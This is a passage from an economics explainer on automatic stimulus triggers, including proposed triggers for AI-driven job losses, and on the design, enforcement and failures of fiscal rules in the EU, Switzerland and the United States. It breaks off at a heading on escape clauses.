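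If unemployment starts at 5 per cent, peaks at 10 and is now 9, the formula pays two thirds of the first-year amount. Payments stop when unemployment is no more than 2 points above the starting rate. In early 2013, just after the payroll tax cut expired, unemployment was about 7.7 per cent, and the formula would still have paid a little under a quarter of the first-year amount. Since the 1970s, though, only the recessions of 1973–75, 1981–82 and 2007–09 would have met the 2-point condition for further payments, so most recessions would have brought a single cheque.

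Dynan and Elmendorf's version of a triggered payment stops when unemployment falls below 5 per cent. They prefer a fixed level because they worry that unemployment may never return to its old rate if the economy was overheated before the recession, or if the sustainable rate has risen since. But a fixed level goes out of date. In 1978 CBO estimated the healthy rate at 6.2 per cent, so payments that stopped only below 5 per cent could have continued indefinitely in a normal economy.

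GAO's 2025 report sets out four principles rather than a formula: support should be timely, temporary, targeted and predictable. It divides these into eight factors. Three concern how support ends. It should stop as the economy recovers, shrink gradually, and add little to the deficit in the long run. Only one concerns when support begins. Feldstein's first ending is not gradual, since payments would stop the month that payrolls turned up. Sahm's sliding scale comes much closer to a gradual withdrawal. One expert GAO interviewed, however, thought people could cope with a sharper cut if they knew the conditions for it in advance. A sliding scale also costs more, and agencies may have to change their systems several times to carry it out.

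Sahm suggests a middle course between a fully automatic rule and a new law for every recession. Congress could settle the size and delivery of the payments beforehand, then vote on whether to make them once the trigger is met. This would let lawmakers decline a payment in a year like 2024 and satisfy their wish to be seen acting. But it would also bring back the risk of delay and deadlock that the trigger was supposed to remove.

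### Triggers for jobs lost to AI

OpenAI has proposed applying the same idea to job losses from AI. Its policy suggestions, published on 6 April 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era*, 2026), include cash, training and wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people who have to take a worse-paid job. This support would expand automatically "when AI-driven disruption exceeds defined thresholds", according to the summary in OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*. The summary doesn't specify how to measure disruption or who would set the thresholds. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes the proposals as "intentionally early and exploratory".

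A trigger based on jobs lost to AI is hard to design because those losses are hard to measure. Official unemployment figures record whether people lost a job, left one or are new to the workforce, but not whether software took over the work. To count the jobs lost to AI, statisticians would have to estimate how many people would have been employed without it. Some cases are clear, such as a firm that replaces its translators with a language model. Others are less clear. A firm may close because a competitor used AI to undercut it. Another may hire fewer graduates, and those it turns away have not been laid off. AI also creates jobs. Rainey attributes part of the 13,000 rise in manufacturing jobs in November 2026 to investment in AI. A trigger would have to specify whether to subtract these jobs from the losses.

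American law has tried something similar for jobs lost to imports. Under Trade Adjustment Assistance, groups of workers petitioned the Department of Labor, whose officials investigated each case and used their discretion to decide whether foreign trade had contributed to the layoffs. Asking employers to report AI layoffs would be quicker, but they could choose whichever explanation suited them, so the figure would be too easy to manipulate.

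On present evidence, measures of AI displacement are not good enough to release money automatically. A trigger based on general unemployment does not need to establish why people lost their jobs, and they need an income whatever the reason. But it can miss a slow rise. Suppose AI raised unemployment by 0.04 points every month. The Sahm gap would settle at 12 × 0.04, or 0.48, and the rule would never turn on, although unemployment would be 2.4 points higher after five years. Catching such a rise requires a longer look-back or a second threshold based on the level of unemployment. Tracking the share of people in work would also help to catch those who stop looking.

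Congress wrote the thresholds for Extended Benefits into law and left the measuring to government statisticians. The same division makes sense here. Companies that sell AI, or use it to reduce their staff, have too much at stake to set the thresholds or measure the indicator.

The end condition would be harder to write for job losses caused by AI than for a recession. Payments after a slump can stop when employment recovers, but if AI permanently replaces an occupation, a programme set to run until those jobs returned would never end. Support tied to each person's loss, such as wage insurance for a fixed number of years, would not need a national end condition.

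## What triggered payments would have done after 2008 and 2020

The United States has never had a triggered programme big enough to replace a stimulus law, so economists can only test one by simulation. Dynan and Elmendorf simulated the 2008 and 2020 recessions with a single fixed formula in place of the main relief and stimulus laws. In their main results, unemployment falls faster after 2008 and inflation stays lower after 2020. The improvement in unemployment is small for the money spent, and the improvement in inflation depends on how prices behave when an economy runs out of spare capacity.

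### How the formula works

The formula sends money to households, much like the stimulus cheques of 2020 and 2021. It starts when the unemployment rate is at least half a percentage point above its level three months earlier. That earlier level becomes the base rate and stays fixed until the payments end. Each month the government pays:

payment = (latest unemployment rate − base rate) × GDP ÷ 12

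GDP, or gross domestic product, is a year's output. Payments stop when unemployment falls below 5 per cent.

If unemployment has risen from 4.0 to 5.5 per cent and GDP is $30 trillion, the 1.5-point rise triggers payments of 1.5 per cent of GDP. That is $450 billion at an annual rate, or $37.5 billion that month. Split equally among 130 million households, each gets about $290. If unemployment then falls to 5.3 per cent, the monthly total drops to $32.5 billion.

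Payments would go out two months after the rise in unemployment that triggers them. For example, the Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes March's unemployment rate in early April, and the simulation assumes that payments go out by the beginning of May.

Since each extra point of unemployment goes with about 2 per cent less output, paying 1 per cent of GDP per point covers roughly half the shortfall. Covering only half adds less debt, carries less risk of overheating the economy and leaves Congress room to add its own help. Dynan and Elmendorf also tried doubling the payment to cover the whole shortfall. In the past quarter-century, their trigger would have fired only for these two recessions, so it would have avoided the Sahm rule's false alarm in 2024.

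### The two recessions rerun

After 2008, the formula pays for much longer than Congress did. Payments begin in July 2008, reach 4 per cent of GDP at an annual rate by the summer of 2009, stay close to that until late 2011, and end after the middle of 2015. They total $2.8 trillion, compared with $1.3 trillion under the laws that the simulation removes.

The formula would have started paying in May 2020, jumped to more than 10 per cent of GDP in June, and ended in March 2022. It would have paid $1.9 trillion in total, much less than the $5.1 trillion Congress enacted. The act of March 2021 alone cost about as much as all the formula's payments.

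The table gives fourth-quarter figures in per cent. Core inflation leaves out food and energy prices.

| Fourth quarter | Unemployment, actual | Unemployment, formula | Core inflation, actual | Core inflation, formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 9.9 | 9.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 2010 | 9.5 | 9.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 2011 | 8.6 | 8.1 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 2020 | 6.8 | 8.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2021 | 4.2 | 5.5 | 4.9 | 3.5 |
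| 2022 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.2 | 3.3 |

After 2008, spending more than twice as much money would have lowered unemployment by only about half a percentage point. About three-quarters of a million more people would have been in work, with no extra inflation, but the recovery would still have been slow.

During the pandemic, the formula would have led to lower inflation but higher unemployment. Core inflation actually peaked near 6 per cent and stayed above 4 per cent from autumn 2021 to summer 2023, whereas under the formula it would never have reached 4 per cent. But about two million more people would have been out of work at the end of 2021, and unemployment would not have fallen to 4 per cent until spring 2023, more than a year later than it did.

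The doubled formula looks better in both recessions. After 2008 it costs $4.4 trillion and returns output to potential very quickly. After 2020 it costs $3.3 trillion, and unemployment falls almost as fast as it did under the enacted laws, with inflation about as low as under the smaller formula. Over the two recessions, the smaller formula costs $4.7 trillion and the doubled one $7.7 trillion, compared with $6.4 trillion for what Congress did. The doubled formula costs less than twice as much as the smaller one because unemployment falls sooner, which reduces the payments.

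Those comparisons assume that Congress passes none of the laws that the simulation removes. But Congress would have been under great pressure to act in 2020 whatever formula was in force. If it had passed the same relief laws, the formula would have added more than $1 trillion to that relief, based on actual unemployment rates.

### How the simulation gets its results

Dynan and Elmendorf start from what actually happened, subtract the estimated effect of the laws, and then add the effect of the formula month by month. The payments lower unemployment, which reduces later payments. Ordinary taxes and benefits work as before. The calculation relies mostly on three rules of thumb.

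The first is the multiplier, the amount by which a dollar of payments raises output. Following the Congressional Budget Office, Dynan and Elmendorf use 83 cents in normal times, with most of the effect in the quarter when the money arrives. For the spring of 2020 they use 49 cents, because people stuck at home had less to spend money on, and they assume households made up half of the missing spending later.

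The second is a supply curve, which shows how far extra demand raises output and how far it raises prices. Below potential output, extra demand does not affect inflation. The first 1 per cent of output above potential raises inflation by one percentage point, and each further per cent raises it by five. Dynan and Elmendorf also cut potential output by 4 per cent for the spring of 2020 to allow for social distancing, and gradually phased out the cut by the summer of 2022.

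The third, Okun's law, is the usual link between output and unemployment. Half the effect on unemployment comes immediately and the rest over the next two quarters.

They also assume the Federal Reserve would have acted the same way. That is reasonable for the years when its interest rate was stuck near zero. By late 2022, though, it was raising rates to fight inflation, and it would probably have raised them less if inflation had been lower. The formula's unemployment figure for 2022 may therefore be too high.

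### The inflation result depends on the supply curve

In the simulation, any part of an increase in demand that does not raise output raises prices instead. Suppose demand rises by 3 per cent in an economy that is at potential. On the main supply curve, output rises by about 1.2 per cent and inflation by 1.8 percentage points. If the rising parts of the curve are only a tenth as steep, output rises by about 2.3 per cent and inflation by 0.7 points.

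Dynan and Elmendorf reran the pandemic years with that flatter curve and without the cut in potential output. In this version, the formula lowers core inflation by 0.5 percentage points at the end of 2021 and 0.7 a year later, instead of 1.4 and 1.9. Unemployment at the end of 2021 is 6.0 per cent, compared with an actual 4.2. Under those assumptions, the lower inflation would not have justified the higher unemployment caused by replacing the relief laws with the smaller formula.

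In the main version, Dynan and Elmendorf assume part of their conclusion, because they set the curve so that the enacted stimulus explains about half of the excess inflation in late 2021 and 2022. Their reasons are that job vacancies rose by more than 50 per cent during 2021, a sign that employers could not find workers to meet demand, and that the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco also attributes about half of the rise in core inflation to demand. But economies have rarely run so far above capacity, so there is little evidence for choosing the curve's shape.

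Official forecasters at the time assumed a much flatter curve. In July 2021, CBO projected that the March 2021 act would push output almost 2.5 per cent above potential in the second half of 2022, yet add only 0.2 points to inflation in 2021 and 2022. The formula would have paid less without anyone having to forecast inflation correctly, which is an advantage if the curve is in fact steep.

### Whether households spend the money

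Published criticism is mostly about the multiplier. In *Do Temporary Cash Transfers Stimulate the Macroeconomy?*, Ramey examined American tax rebates in 2001 and 2008 and one-off payments in Singapore and Australia, and concluded that they probably gave the wider economy little or no stimulus. Taylor (2021) made a similar argument about the pandemic cheques. Many household studies find that people spend a good part of such payments, but Ramey (2026) argues in *The Micro and Macro Effects of Government Household Transfers* that the effect does not show up in the national totals of advanced countries.

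The effect of stimulus cheques on spending is hard to measure because governments usually send them when a recession is already cutting spending. In *The Macroeconomic Effect of Stimulus Checks*, Guerreiro, Hazell and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by studying payments unrelated to recessions. After the Second World War, the US government's life-insurance fund for servicemen returned a surplus to veterans because fewer servicemen had died than it had allowed for. The largest payment, in January 1950, averaged about $2,500 in today's money and went to roughly a third of adult men. Across 24 payment dates, including some for temporary Social Security payments, each dollar raised consumption by about a dollar after six months and by more than two dollars after a year.

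This is better evidence than a rebate sent in the middle of a slump, though it comes from a very different economy. Consumption kept rising for about a year after the money arrived, whereas Dynan and Elmendorf assume most of the effect comes within one quarter. If the slower pattern still holds, payments could keep raising demand well after unemployment had come back down and the formula had cut them back.

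Halving the multiplier reduces the formula's effect on core inflation to about half a point in late 2021 and 2022. For the earlier recession, Dynan and Elmendorf report that with the halved multiplier, the formula leaves unemployment at 9.7 per cent at the end of 2010, slightly worse than the actual 9.5, despite payments of $3.3 trillion. That figure is hard to reconcile with their description of halving the effects of both the formula and the enacted laws, which should shrink the formula's advantage rather than reverse it. If Ramey is right that the effect is close to zero, the formula would have done almost nothing for employment, and the case for it would rest on helping families through a slump.

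### What Congress could see in March 2020

In March 2020, Congress acted more than a month before the formula would have triggered any payments, because Congress did not wait for unemployment figures. President Trump signed the largest of that spring's relief acts on 27 March, and by the end of April Congress had passed four laws worth about $2.4 trillion. The formula's first payments would have come in May and its large payments only in June, because those depended on April's unemployment figure.

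That advantage depends on a shock that everyone can see. Blanchard (2024), in *Fiscal policy as a stabilization tool*, treats the pandemic as an exception to the American pattern, in which Congress responds strongly but late. Blanchard and Summers (2020) found in *Automatic Stabilizers in a Low-Rate Environment* that after the recession of 1990, new budget decisions began to support the economy only late in the slump. Congress passed a $124 billion stimulus in February 2008, five months before the formula would have made its first payment. But its next large stimulus came a year later, after the financial crisis had made the recession much worse. The formula would have raised its payments every month in between.

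Congress can also choose whom to help. In June 2020 the formula would have paid out roughly $180 billion, or about $1,400 per household if split equally. The $600 weekly supplement alone gave each recipient about $2,600 a month. The formula would have reached the self-employed people whom regular unemployment insurance left out, but it would have paid just as much to people who had kept their jobs. Families who had never filed a tax return might have received nothing, since the government would not have had their details. Dynan and Elmendorf accept that Congress would still have needed separate programmes for failing mortgages after 2008 and for public health in 2020.

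### When supply falls instead of demand

An unemployment trigger also pays out when supply falls, and the money then adds to inflation. The Sahm rule would have turned on in April 1974, during an oil crisis, when American prices were rising by about 10 per cent a year.

Blanchard's estimate that demand shocks cause most swings in unemployment is only partly reassuring, because the method behind it treats any shock whose effect on output fades as a demand shock. Blanchard himself gives the pandemic as a counterexample, since it was a supply shock and mostly temporary.

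Mistaking a lasting change for a slump can be expensive. Suppose the healthy rate of unemployment rises for good, and the rule corrects only a fraction k of its error each year. If interest rates equal the economy's growth rate, Blanchard's formula for the extra debt becomes:

extra debt = payment per point × lasting rise in points × (1 − k) ÷ k

If payments are 1 per cent of GDP per point, k is 0.2 and the rate rises permanently by one point, the mistake adds 4 per cent of GDP to the debt, or $1.2 trillion in a $30 trillion economy. Dynan and Elmendorf's formula never corrects its base rate, so only the 5 per cent cut-off protects against this mistake.

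AI could cause a mistake of this kind. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) describes a scenario in which AI gradually raises unemployment by 2 points while output grows faster than before. As with the Sahm rule, a rise that slow would not start the payments. But if an ordinary recession started them, unemployment might never fall back below 5 per cent, so the government would keep stimulating an economy that was not short of demand. Displaced workers would still need help, but payments designed to revive spending are a poor way to provide it.

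### Adding inflation to the trigger

Dynan and Elmendorf suggest that future research could add inflation to the formula, since consumer prices come out monthly, about as fast as unemployment figures. A simple version, with a weight invented here, would be:

payment (% of GDP) = rise in unemployment − ½ × (inflation − 2)

The rule pays 2.5 per cent of GDP in a slump that raises unemployment by 2 points and leaves inflation at 1 per cent, but nothing in an oil crisis with the same rise in unemployment and inflation at 6 per cent.

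With inflation added, the formula would have withheld payments in the summer of 2008, just as the financial crisis was about to deepen, because consumer prices were rising by about 5 per cent a year, largely due to oil. Using core inflation, which leaves out energy, would have avoided that mistake. But it would also make the formula slow to respond to the next oil shock, and responding to oil shocks is the main reason for including inflation at all.

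An inflation term in the formula would not have done much in 2021, because core inflation passed 4 per cent only in the autumn, months after Congress had passed its last relief act. In the simulation, inflation is lower because the formula pays out less from the start.

Blanchard and Summers think triggers that combine several indicators are "probably infeasible". That seems too strong for a formula with two published inputs, though choosing the weight is a political decision. A household that loses a job during an oil crisis also faces higher prices, and this formula would cut its payment because of them. Lawmakers could instead exempt unemployment benefits from the inflation test and apply it only to payments that go to everyone.

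## Limits on deficits and debt, and why governments break them

Stimulus payments on the scale simulated for 2008 and 2020 would raise a government's deficit by several per cent of output, and most governments have promised to keep their deficits below a set limit. In the IMF study *Fiscal Rules and Fiscal Councils*, Alonso, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) counted 122 economies with at least one fiscal rule at the end of 2024, more than twice as many as in 2000. Over the previous two decades, countries with these limits exceeded their deficit limits 47 per cent of the time on average, and their debt limits 44 per cent.

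Some limits fail because they depend on figures that later turn out to be wrong, and others because they require cuts that lawmakers are unwilling to make. All the limits described here are fixed formulas.

### Four types of limit

The European Union sets four limits, each of a different type. The European Fiscal Board's *Compliance Tracker*, a database kept by the secretariat of the EU's budget watchdog, defines them in numbers:

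| Type | Formula | EU limit since 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Budget balance | deficit ÷ GDP ≤ limit | 3% of GDP |
| Structural balance | balance − one-off items − s × output gap ≥ limit | −1.5% of GDP |
| Debt | debt ÷ GDP ≤ limit | 60% of GDP |
| Spending | yearly growth of spending ≤ limit | Set for each country by EU ministers |

The balance is revenue minus spending, so a deficit is a negative balance. In the structural formula, every term is a percentage of GDP, and s is how many points the balance worsens when output falls by 1 per cent relative to potential. A country over the debt or structural limit can still comply by reducing its debt or structural deficit fast enough. For example, if its debt is above 90 per cent of GDP, the ratio must fall by at least one point a year.

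A debt limit comes closest to what governments ultimately care about, but it gives little guidance for a single year's budget, because debt also moves with interest rates and exchange rates. A spending limit is the easiest to apply, since governments control their spending more directly than their revenue, and it doesn't require cuts when a recession reduces tax receipts. On its own, though, it doesn't prevent tax cuts that a country can't afford, and governments may meet it by cutting investment.

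Many countries combine several types of fiscal rules, and the average is 2.8 rules per country. Having several rules makes it harder for the public to track compliance, and governments may choose to obey whichever rule is easiest.

### The same recession under two limits

Suppose a country's output is at potential and its deficit is 1.5 per cent of GDP. For each percentage point that output falls below potential, the deficit rises by 0.5 points of GDP (s = 0.5), a typical value in Europe. If output falls to 5 per cent below potential, lower tax receipts and higher benefit payments add 0.5 × 5, or 2.5 points, and the deficit rises to 4 per cent.

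Under a plain ceiling of 3 per cent, the government has to reduce the deficit by 1 per cent of GDP through spending cuts or tax rises. But cuts reduce demand. If each 1 per cent of GDP in cuts lowers output by 1 per cent, lower tax revenue and higher benefit spending offset half of the saving. The government must therefore cut spending by 2 per cent of GDP to reach the ceiling, which leaves output 7 per cent below potential.

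Under a structural limit, the calculation is:

structural balance = −4 − 0.5 × (−5) = −1.5

The structural balance has not changed, so the government doesn't have to cut anything and the automatic stabilizers can do their work.

The two limits also differ in a boom. If output is 4 per cent above potential, the same budget shows a surplus of 0.5 per cent. The plain ceiling would allow another 3.5 per cent of GDP in spending or tax cuts while the economy is overheating. The structural balance is still −1.5 per cent, so a structural limit set at that level would allow no extra spending or tax cuts.

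### Output gaps that change after the budget

The structural limit works properly only if officials know the output gap when they write the budget, but they have to estimate it, usually by fitting a smooth trend to past output and forecasts. In a boom the forecasts tend to be optimistic, which raises the trend and makes the boom look like ordinary growth. After a recession, the same method gives a lower trend for the boom years, and economists find that output had been well above potential.

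If officials in the boom example wrongly estimate the gap at zero, they will treat the surplus of 0.5 per cent as lasting and conclude that they can spend another 2 per cent of GDP without breaking the structural limit.

Something similar happened in Europe before 2008. *Real-Time Analysis of the Revisions to the Structural Position of Public Finances* (Burriel, González-Díez and colleagues, 2021) compares the European Commission's first estimates of the structural balance in 14 EU countries and Britain with its figures from autumn 2020. For 2003 to 2007, the first estimates were close to zero on average, so the rules seemed to require little or no tightening. The Commission later lowered them by an average of 1.29 per cent of GDP. The EU normally asked countries that had not reached their target to improve by 0.5 per cent of GDP a year, so the average revision equalled more than two years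 of improvement at that rate. The revisions ranged from zero in Germany to 4.5 per cent of GDP in Greece.

A better method of estimating potential output would have removed only part of the error, because some governments, especially those of Greece and Portugal, had reported deficits that later proved much larger. Statisticians also later raised their figures for actual output in the boom years.

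In Spain the reported deficits were roughly right, and the error was mostly in the estimated output gap. The government ran a surplus of 2.2 per cent of GDP in 2007, and the Commission estimated that output was 0.4 per cent below potential, so the whole surplus appeared structural. Later estimates put output 3.2 per cent above potential on average during the boom, which means the boom had improved the budget balance by about 1.7 per cent of GDP, a gain that would disappear when it ended. Believing it had money to spare, the government responded to the crisis with measures including a €400 tax rebate and a fund for local building projects. Its deficit reached 10.3 per cent of GDP in 2009.

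The IMF's estimates had a similar bias. *How Informative Are Real Time Output Gap Estimates in Europe?* (Kangur, Kirabaeva and colleagues, 2019) found that between 1994 and 2017 the IMF's first estimates put output in several large euro-area countries at an average of close to 2 per cent below potential. The gap should average about zero over such a long period, and later estimates removed most of the difference. Slightly more than half of the bias came from the judgement of IMF staff, and most of the rest came from growth forecasts that missed recessions. If s is 0.5, estimating the gap 2 points too low understates the structural deficit by 1 per cent of GDP every year.

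Debt also grew faster than forecast in the countries where the IMF had overestimated spare capacity the most. Those overestimates may have encouraged borrowing, but the same optimism about growth could have produced both errors.

### Europe after 2008

European governments first responded to the crisis with stimulus. The stimulus and the automatic stabilizers together worsened the average budget balance by about 6 per cent of GDP between 2008 and 2009. Most countries were then over the 3 per cent ceiling, and the Commission opened excessive deficit procedures against most members. These procedures are the EU's formal process for bringing a deficit back under the limit. From 2010 to 2013, the countries that Burriel and colleagues studied reduced their structural deficits by an average of 3 per cent of GDP, although their economies were still weak.

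Spain's experience resembles the worked example. According to estimates made at the time, cuts and tax rises improved its structural balance by about 6 per cent of GDP over those four years. But the output gap widened from −3.6 to −8.1 per cent, partly because of a banking crisis, and the actual deficit fell by only 3.6 per cent of GDP.

Burriel and colleagues conclude that tightening in a weak economy delayed the recovery. They don't think wrong estimates of the output gap caused the tightening, because the Commission later hardly changed its estimates for 2009 to 2013. Of the five countries that tightened most, only Greece and Spain had later estimates that looked better, by around 1 per cent of GDP, which is small compared with their structural deficits of 14.6 and 8.7 per cent in 2009.

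There are two reasons to doubt that conclusion. First, *An exploration of real-time revisions of output gap estimates across European countries* (Hernández de Cos, Lacuesta and Moral-Benito, 2016) found that estimates from 2002 to 2014 did understate spare capacity in recessions, which makes structural deficits look larger than they are. Second, the cuts may have done lasting damage to output, so that the low estimates of potential came true. Burriel and colleagues reply that this damage would have to be very large to explain figures published a decade later.

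Even if the cuts prolonged the slump, the rules were not necessarily to blame. Spain turned to austerity in May 2010, the month Greece accepted a rescue package. Countries that lenders no longer trusted would have had to cut their deficits under any rule. The Netherlands is a clearer case of the rules' influence, because it could still borrow cheaply. In April 2012 its government collapsed in a dispute over cuts to bring the next year's deficit under 3 per cent of GDP, and within days five parties agreed on a package to do so.

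The EU added stricter rules in 2012 through the Fiscal Compact, a treaty that 22 of its members adopted. In a preliminary paper, *European Fiscal Policy and the Fiscal Compact*, Vespermann (2021) finds that governments' budget decisions did more to counter the business cycle after the Compact than before it, especially where public finances were weak. This is evidence against the claim that stricter rules always make recessions worse, but we can learn little from it about the cuts of 2010 and 2011, which came before the Compact.

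### How often countries comply

EU members met the four limits in just over half of all cases between 1998 and 2021. Sweden, Denmark and Estonia complied at least two thirds of the time, while France, Italy, Greece and Portugal complied a third of the time or less. In 2007, just before the crisis, more than 80 per cent of members met the deficit and debt limits, which made public finances look sound, but far fewer met the structural and spending limits.

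Enforcement has been weak against large countries. In November 2003, EU finance ministers refused to take the next step against France and Germany, whose deficits were above 3 per cent of GDP. They later changed the rules to give more weight to the structural balance. When the EU began to tolerate deviations of up to 0.5 per cent of GDP from the structural and spending limits, countries that missed the limits tended to miss them by about that much.

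Compliance is also poor elsewhere. Alonso and colleagues report that between 2009 and 2019, about 60 per cent of advanced economies and 40 per cent of developing ones did not comply with their debt rules. For deficit limits, the figures were about 20 and 40 per cent. In 2020, more than 80 per cent of countries with a deficit limit exceeded it. Many did so legally because they had suspended their rules for the emergency, and some limits had not yet taken effect.

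Five years after the pandemic began, about 40 per cent of advanced economies and 60 per cent of developing ones were still over their deficit limits, typically by 2 to 2.5 per cent of GDP. Alonso and colleagues estimate that 58 per cent of an excess deficit remains a year later, so a typical excess of 1.9 per cent of GDP takes four to five years to fade. They estimate that 87 per cent of excess debt remains after one year, which leaves a quarter of it after ten years.

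More than two thirds of countries with fiscal rules changed them between 2020 and 2024, and nearly half loosened their targets. The Eastern Caribbean Currency Union gave its members five more years, until 2035, to bring debt down to 60 per cent of GDP. The West African monetary union suspended its rules in April 2020 and has not formally restored them. In many cases the changes did not improve compliance.

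The EU's 2024 reform gave each country its own spending path, which depends less on yearly estimates of the output gap. The European Fiscal Board's *The implementation of national medium-term fiscal structural plans* (2026) reports early signs that some governments are raising their spending paths when growth is better than expected and lowering them when it is worse, an old problem that makes booms and slumps more extreme.

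Ten EU members were under the excessive deficit procedure in June 2026, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission grants limited fiscal flexibility to EU countries*. The European Commission's *Questions and answers on the 2026 European Semester Spring Package* (2026) proposed adding Bulgaria. An EU official told Agence Europe that nine of the ten were keeping "sufficiently" to their spending paths. A country can now be well over the 3 per cent deficit ceiling and still be doing what the EU asks.

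### Correction mechanisms

A correction mechanism sets out what a government must do after it breaks a limit or, in some countries, when it comes close to breaking one. Alonso and colleagues find that around 40 per cent of countries with fiscal rules have one, up from 4 per cent in 2000, although the IMF's own summary of their study gives the current share as about a third. Many of these mechanisms require little more than a report or a plan. Others specify the size of the correction, and a few specify the measures the government must take.

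Costa Rica has one of the most detailed mechanisms. It limits the growth of public spending to a share of average economic growth over the previous four years, and the share shrinks as debt rises. If debt exceeds 60 per cent of GDP, the limit covers all spending, and the law also restricts increases in pensions and public salaries. According to *Fiscal Rules and Fiscal Councils* (Davoodi, Elger and colleagues, 2022), an earlier edition of the IMF study, Poland has a series of triggers below its debt limit that require larger adjustments as debt approaches the limit.

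Lenders seem to value such commitments. Acalin, Martinez and Roch (2025), in *Fiscal Rules, Robust Correction Mechanisms, and Sovereign Spreads*, studied the only six countries they could find with measures specified in advance: Armenia, Costa Rica, Cyprus, the Czech Republic, Poland and Slovakia. They compared each with a combination of other countries whose borrowing costs had moved similarly before the law passed. Over the following year, the interest that the six paid above a risk-free rate fell by about a quarter relative to the comparison groups, or 0.75 percentage points for the average country. That would save $75 million a year on $10 billion of new borrowing.

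Six countries is a small sample, and other events affected some of them. Armenia's borrowing costs had started to fall before its law passed, and Costa Rica agreed to IMF loan programmes in 2020 and 2021. Lower interest rates show that lenders expected the rules to work, not that governments made the cuts. Costa Rica has since tried to comply with its rule partly by excluding some items from it.

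The Fiscal Compact required its members to adopt automatic corrections in national law. But *Enforcement of Fiscal Rules* (Larch, Busse and Jankovics, 2021) found that many countries started the correction only after a formal decision by the EU. The correction therefore depended on the political bargaining it was supposed to replace. Countries with better-designed mechanisms tended to comply better, but so did countries with effective governments and those where the press paid attention to the national watchdog. The 2024 reform ended the Compact in practice (Larch, Jankovics and Busse, *Enforcement of EU Fiscal Rules*).

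### The Swiss debt brake

Switzerland's federal government has kept to its limit for more than two decades. In 2001, 85 per cent of voters approved a constitutional "debt brake", which took effect in 2003. It is a spending limit that adjusts for the business cycle:

spending ceiling = expected revenue × (trend output ÷ expected output)

If the government expects revenue of 70 billion francs and trend output is 2 per cent above expected output, it may spend 71.4 billion and run a deficit of 1.4 billion. In a boom, trend output is below expected output, and the government must run a surplus.

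Under the correction mechanism, officials recalculate the spending ceiling with the year's final figures and record any difference between it and actual spending in a separate account. If the account falls into deficit, the government must make up the shortfall in later budgets, and must eliminate any part above 6 per cent of yearly spending within three years. Most correction mechanisms only require a return to the limit. Alonso and colleagues list only eight countries that require governments to make up accumulated overshoots.

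Federal debt fell from about 130 billion francs in 2005 to 97 billion in 2019. That left plenty of room to borrow during the pandemic, when parliament used the provision for extraordinary spending to take on roughly 30 billion francs of debt.

Lawmakers have adjusted the rule when complying would have been too painful. Revenue fell so sharply as the brake took effect that parliament phased in the savings until 2007. It later gave the government until 2035 to offset the pandemic spending. Both were limited exceptions with end dates, and the ordinary ceiling stayed in place.

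The brake relies on an estimated trend, as the EU's structural limit does. Swiss finances have usually turned out better than planned, because departments underspend their budgets and revenue often exceeds the forecast. The account has therefore rarely required painful cuts. Switzerland also started with moderate debt and broad public support, so copying the formula elsewhere would not be enough to reproduce the result.

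### Automatic cuts in the United States

Congress tried a much harsher correction in 1985 with the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act, which set deficit targets that fell from $172 billion in fiscal year 1986 to zero in 1991. If the forecast deficit was too far above the target, the government had to make uniform percentage cuts, with half the savings coming from defence and half from other programmes. The act exempted Social Security pensions and many programmes for the poor.

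Under the act, two budget offices estimated the deficit and the necessary cuts. The Comptroller General, the head of Congress's audit office, reviewed their figures and made the final calculation. The president then had to order the resulting cuts without changing them.

The Supreme Court struck down this arrangement in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986). It held that an official whom Congress can remove from office, such as the Comptroller General, may not carry out the laws. The Court rejected the argument by the act's defenders that the job was mostly arithmetic, because the Comptroller General had to interpret the act and judge the estimates, and the president had to obey the result. Even a detailed formula therefore needs someone with the legal authority to apply it.

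In 1987 Congress gave the job to the president's budget office and moved the zero target to 1993. This was lawful, but it let an administration that wanted to avoid cuts produce the forecast that triggered them. The cuts also depended only on the forecast, so nothing happened if the actual deficit was larger. Congress could meet a target on paper by moving a military payday into the previous fiscal year. The deficit for 1990 was $221 billion, against a revised target of $100 billion. With the economy entering a recession, the next round would have required more than $80 billion in cuts, and Congress replaced the targets with limits on spending.

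A later set of automatic cuts did take effect, although lawmakers had designed them to be unacceptable in order to force a deal. In 2011 Congress asked a committee from both parties to find at least $1.2 trillion in savings over ten years. If it failed, "sequestration" would cut defence and domestic programmes by about the same amount. The committee failed, and in March 2013, when unemployment was about 7.5 per cent, $85 billion of cuts for that fiscal year began. CBO estimated that without them, there would have been about 750,000 more full-time jobs by the end of the year.

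Nearly everyone in Congress disliked these cuts, but Republicans and Democrats could not agree whether to replace them with higher taxes or with other cuts. When unpaid leave for air traffic controllers began to delay flights in April, Congress passed a remedy within a week, with support from both parties. From 2014 it also repeatedly raised the spending limits.

The formula for doctors' fees in Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, had less protection because both parties wanted to override it. A 1997 law tied the target for total spending on doctors' services to growth in costs, enrolment and the economy. If spending exceeded the target, the formula cut every doctor's fee the following year. An individual doctor had no reason to order fewer tests, because the saving would be spread across the whole profession.

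Fees fell by about 5 per cent in 2002. Doctors protested and warned that they would stop seeing Medicare patients, and Congress passed 17 laws overriding every later cut. These laws usually postponed the cut without forgiving the accumulated excess, so the scheduled reduction grew from about 4 per cent for 2003 to 21 per cent for 2010, which made it even harder to accept.

Congress had the same problem as the government in Kydland and Prescott's flood plain example. It could threaten to cut fees, but when a cut was due it always preferred to pay, and doctors knew this. A legislature can usually repeal its own rule with the same kind of vote that created it, so an automatic cut takes effect only if lawmakers can tolerate the result or can't agree on an alternative. The Swiss brake has mostly met the first condition, and sequestration met the second until it delayed flights. The fee formula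 met neither, and in April 2015 Congress repealed it by 392 to 37 in the House and 92 to 8 in the Senate.

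## Escape clauses that suspend fiscal rules, and how the rules return

When a fiscal rule requires cuts that lawmakers can't accept, they tend to break or repeal it. An escape clause lets them legally suspend the rule for a time instead, in stated circumstances such as a war, a natural disaster or a deep recession. The rules are fixed formulas, but in most countries someone has to judge whether the emergency is serious enough to suspend them.

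In 2020 dozens of governments used these clauses to borrow quickly. Restoring the rules took much longer.

### The parts of a clause

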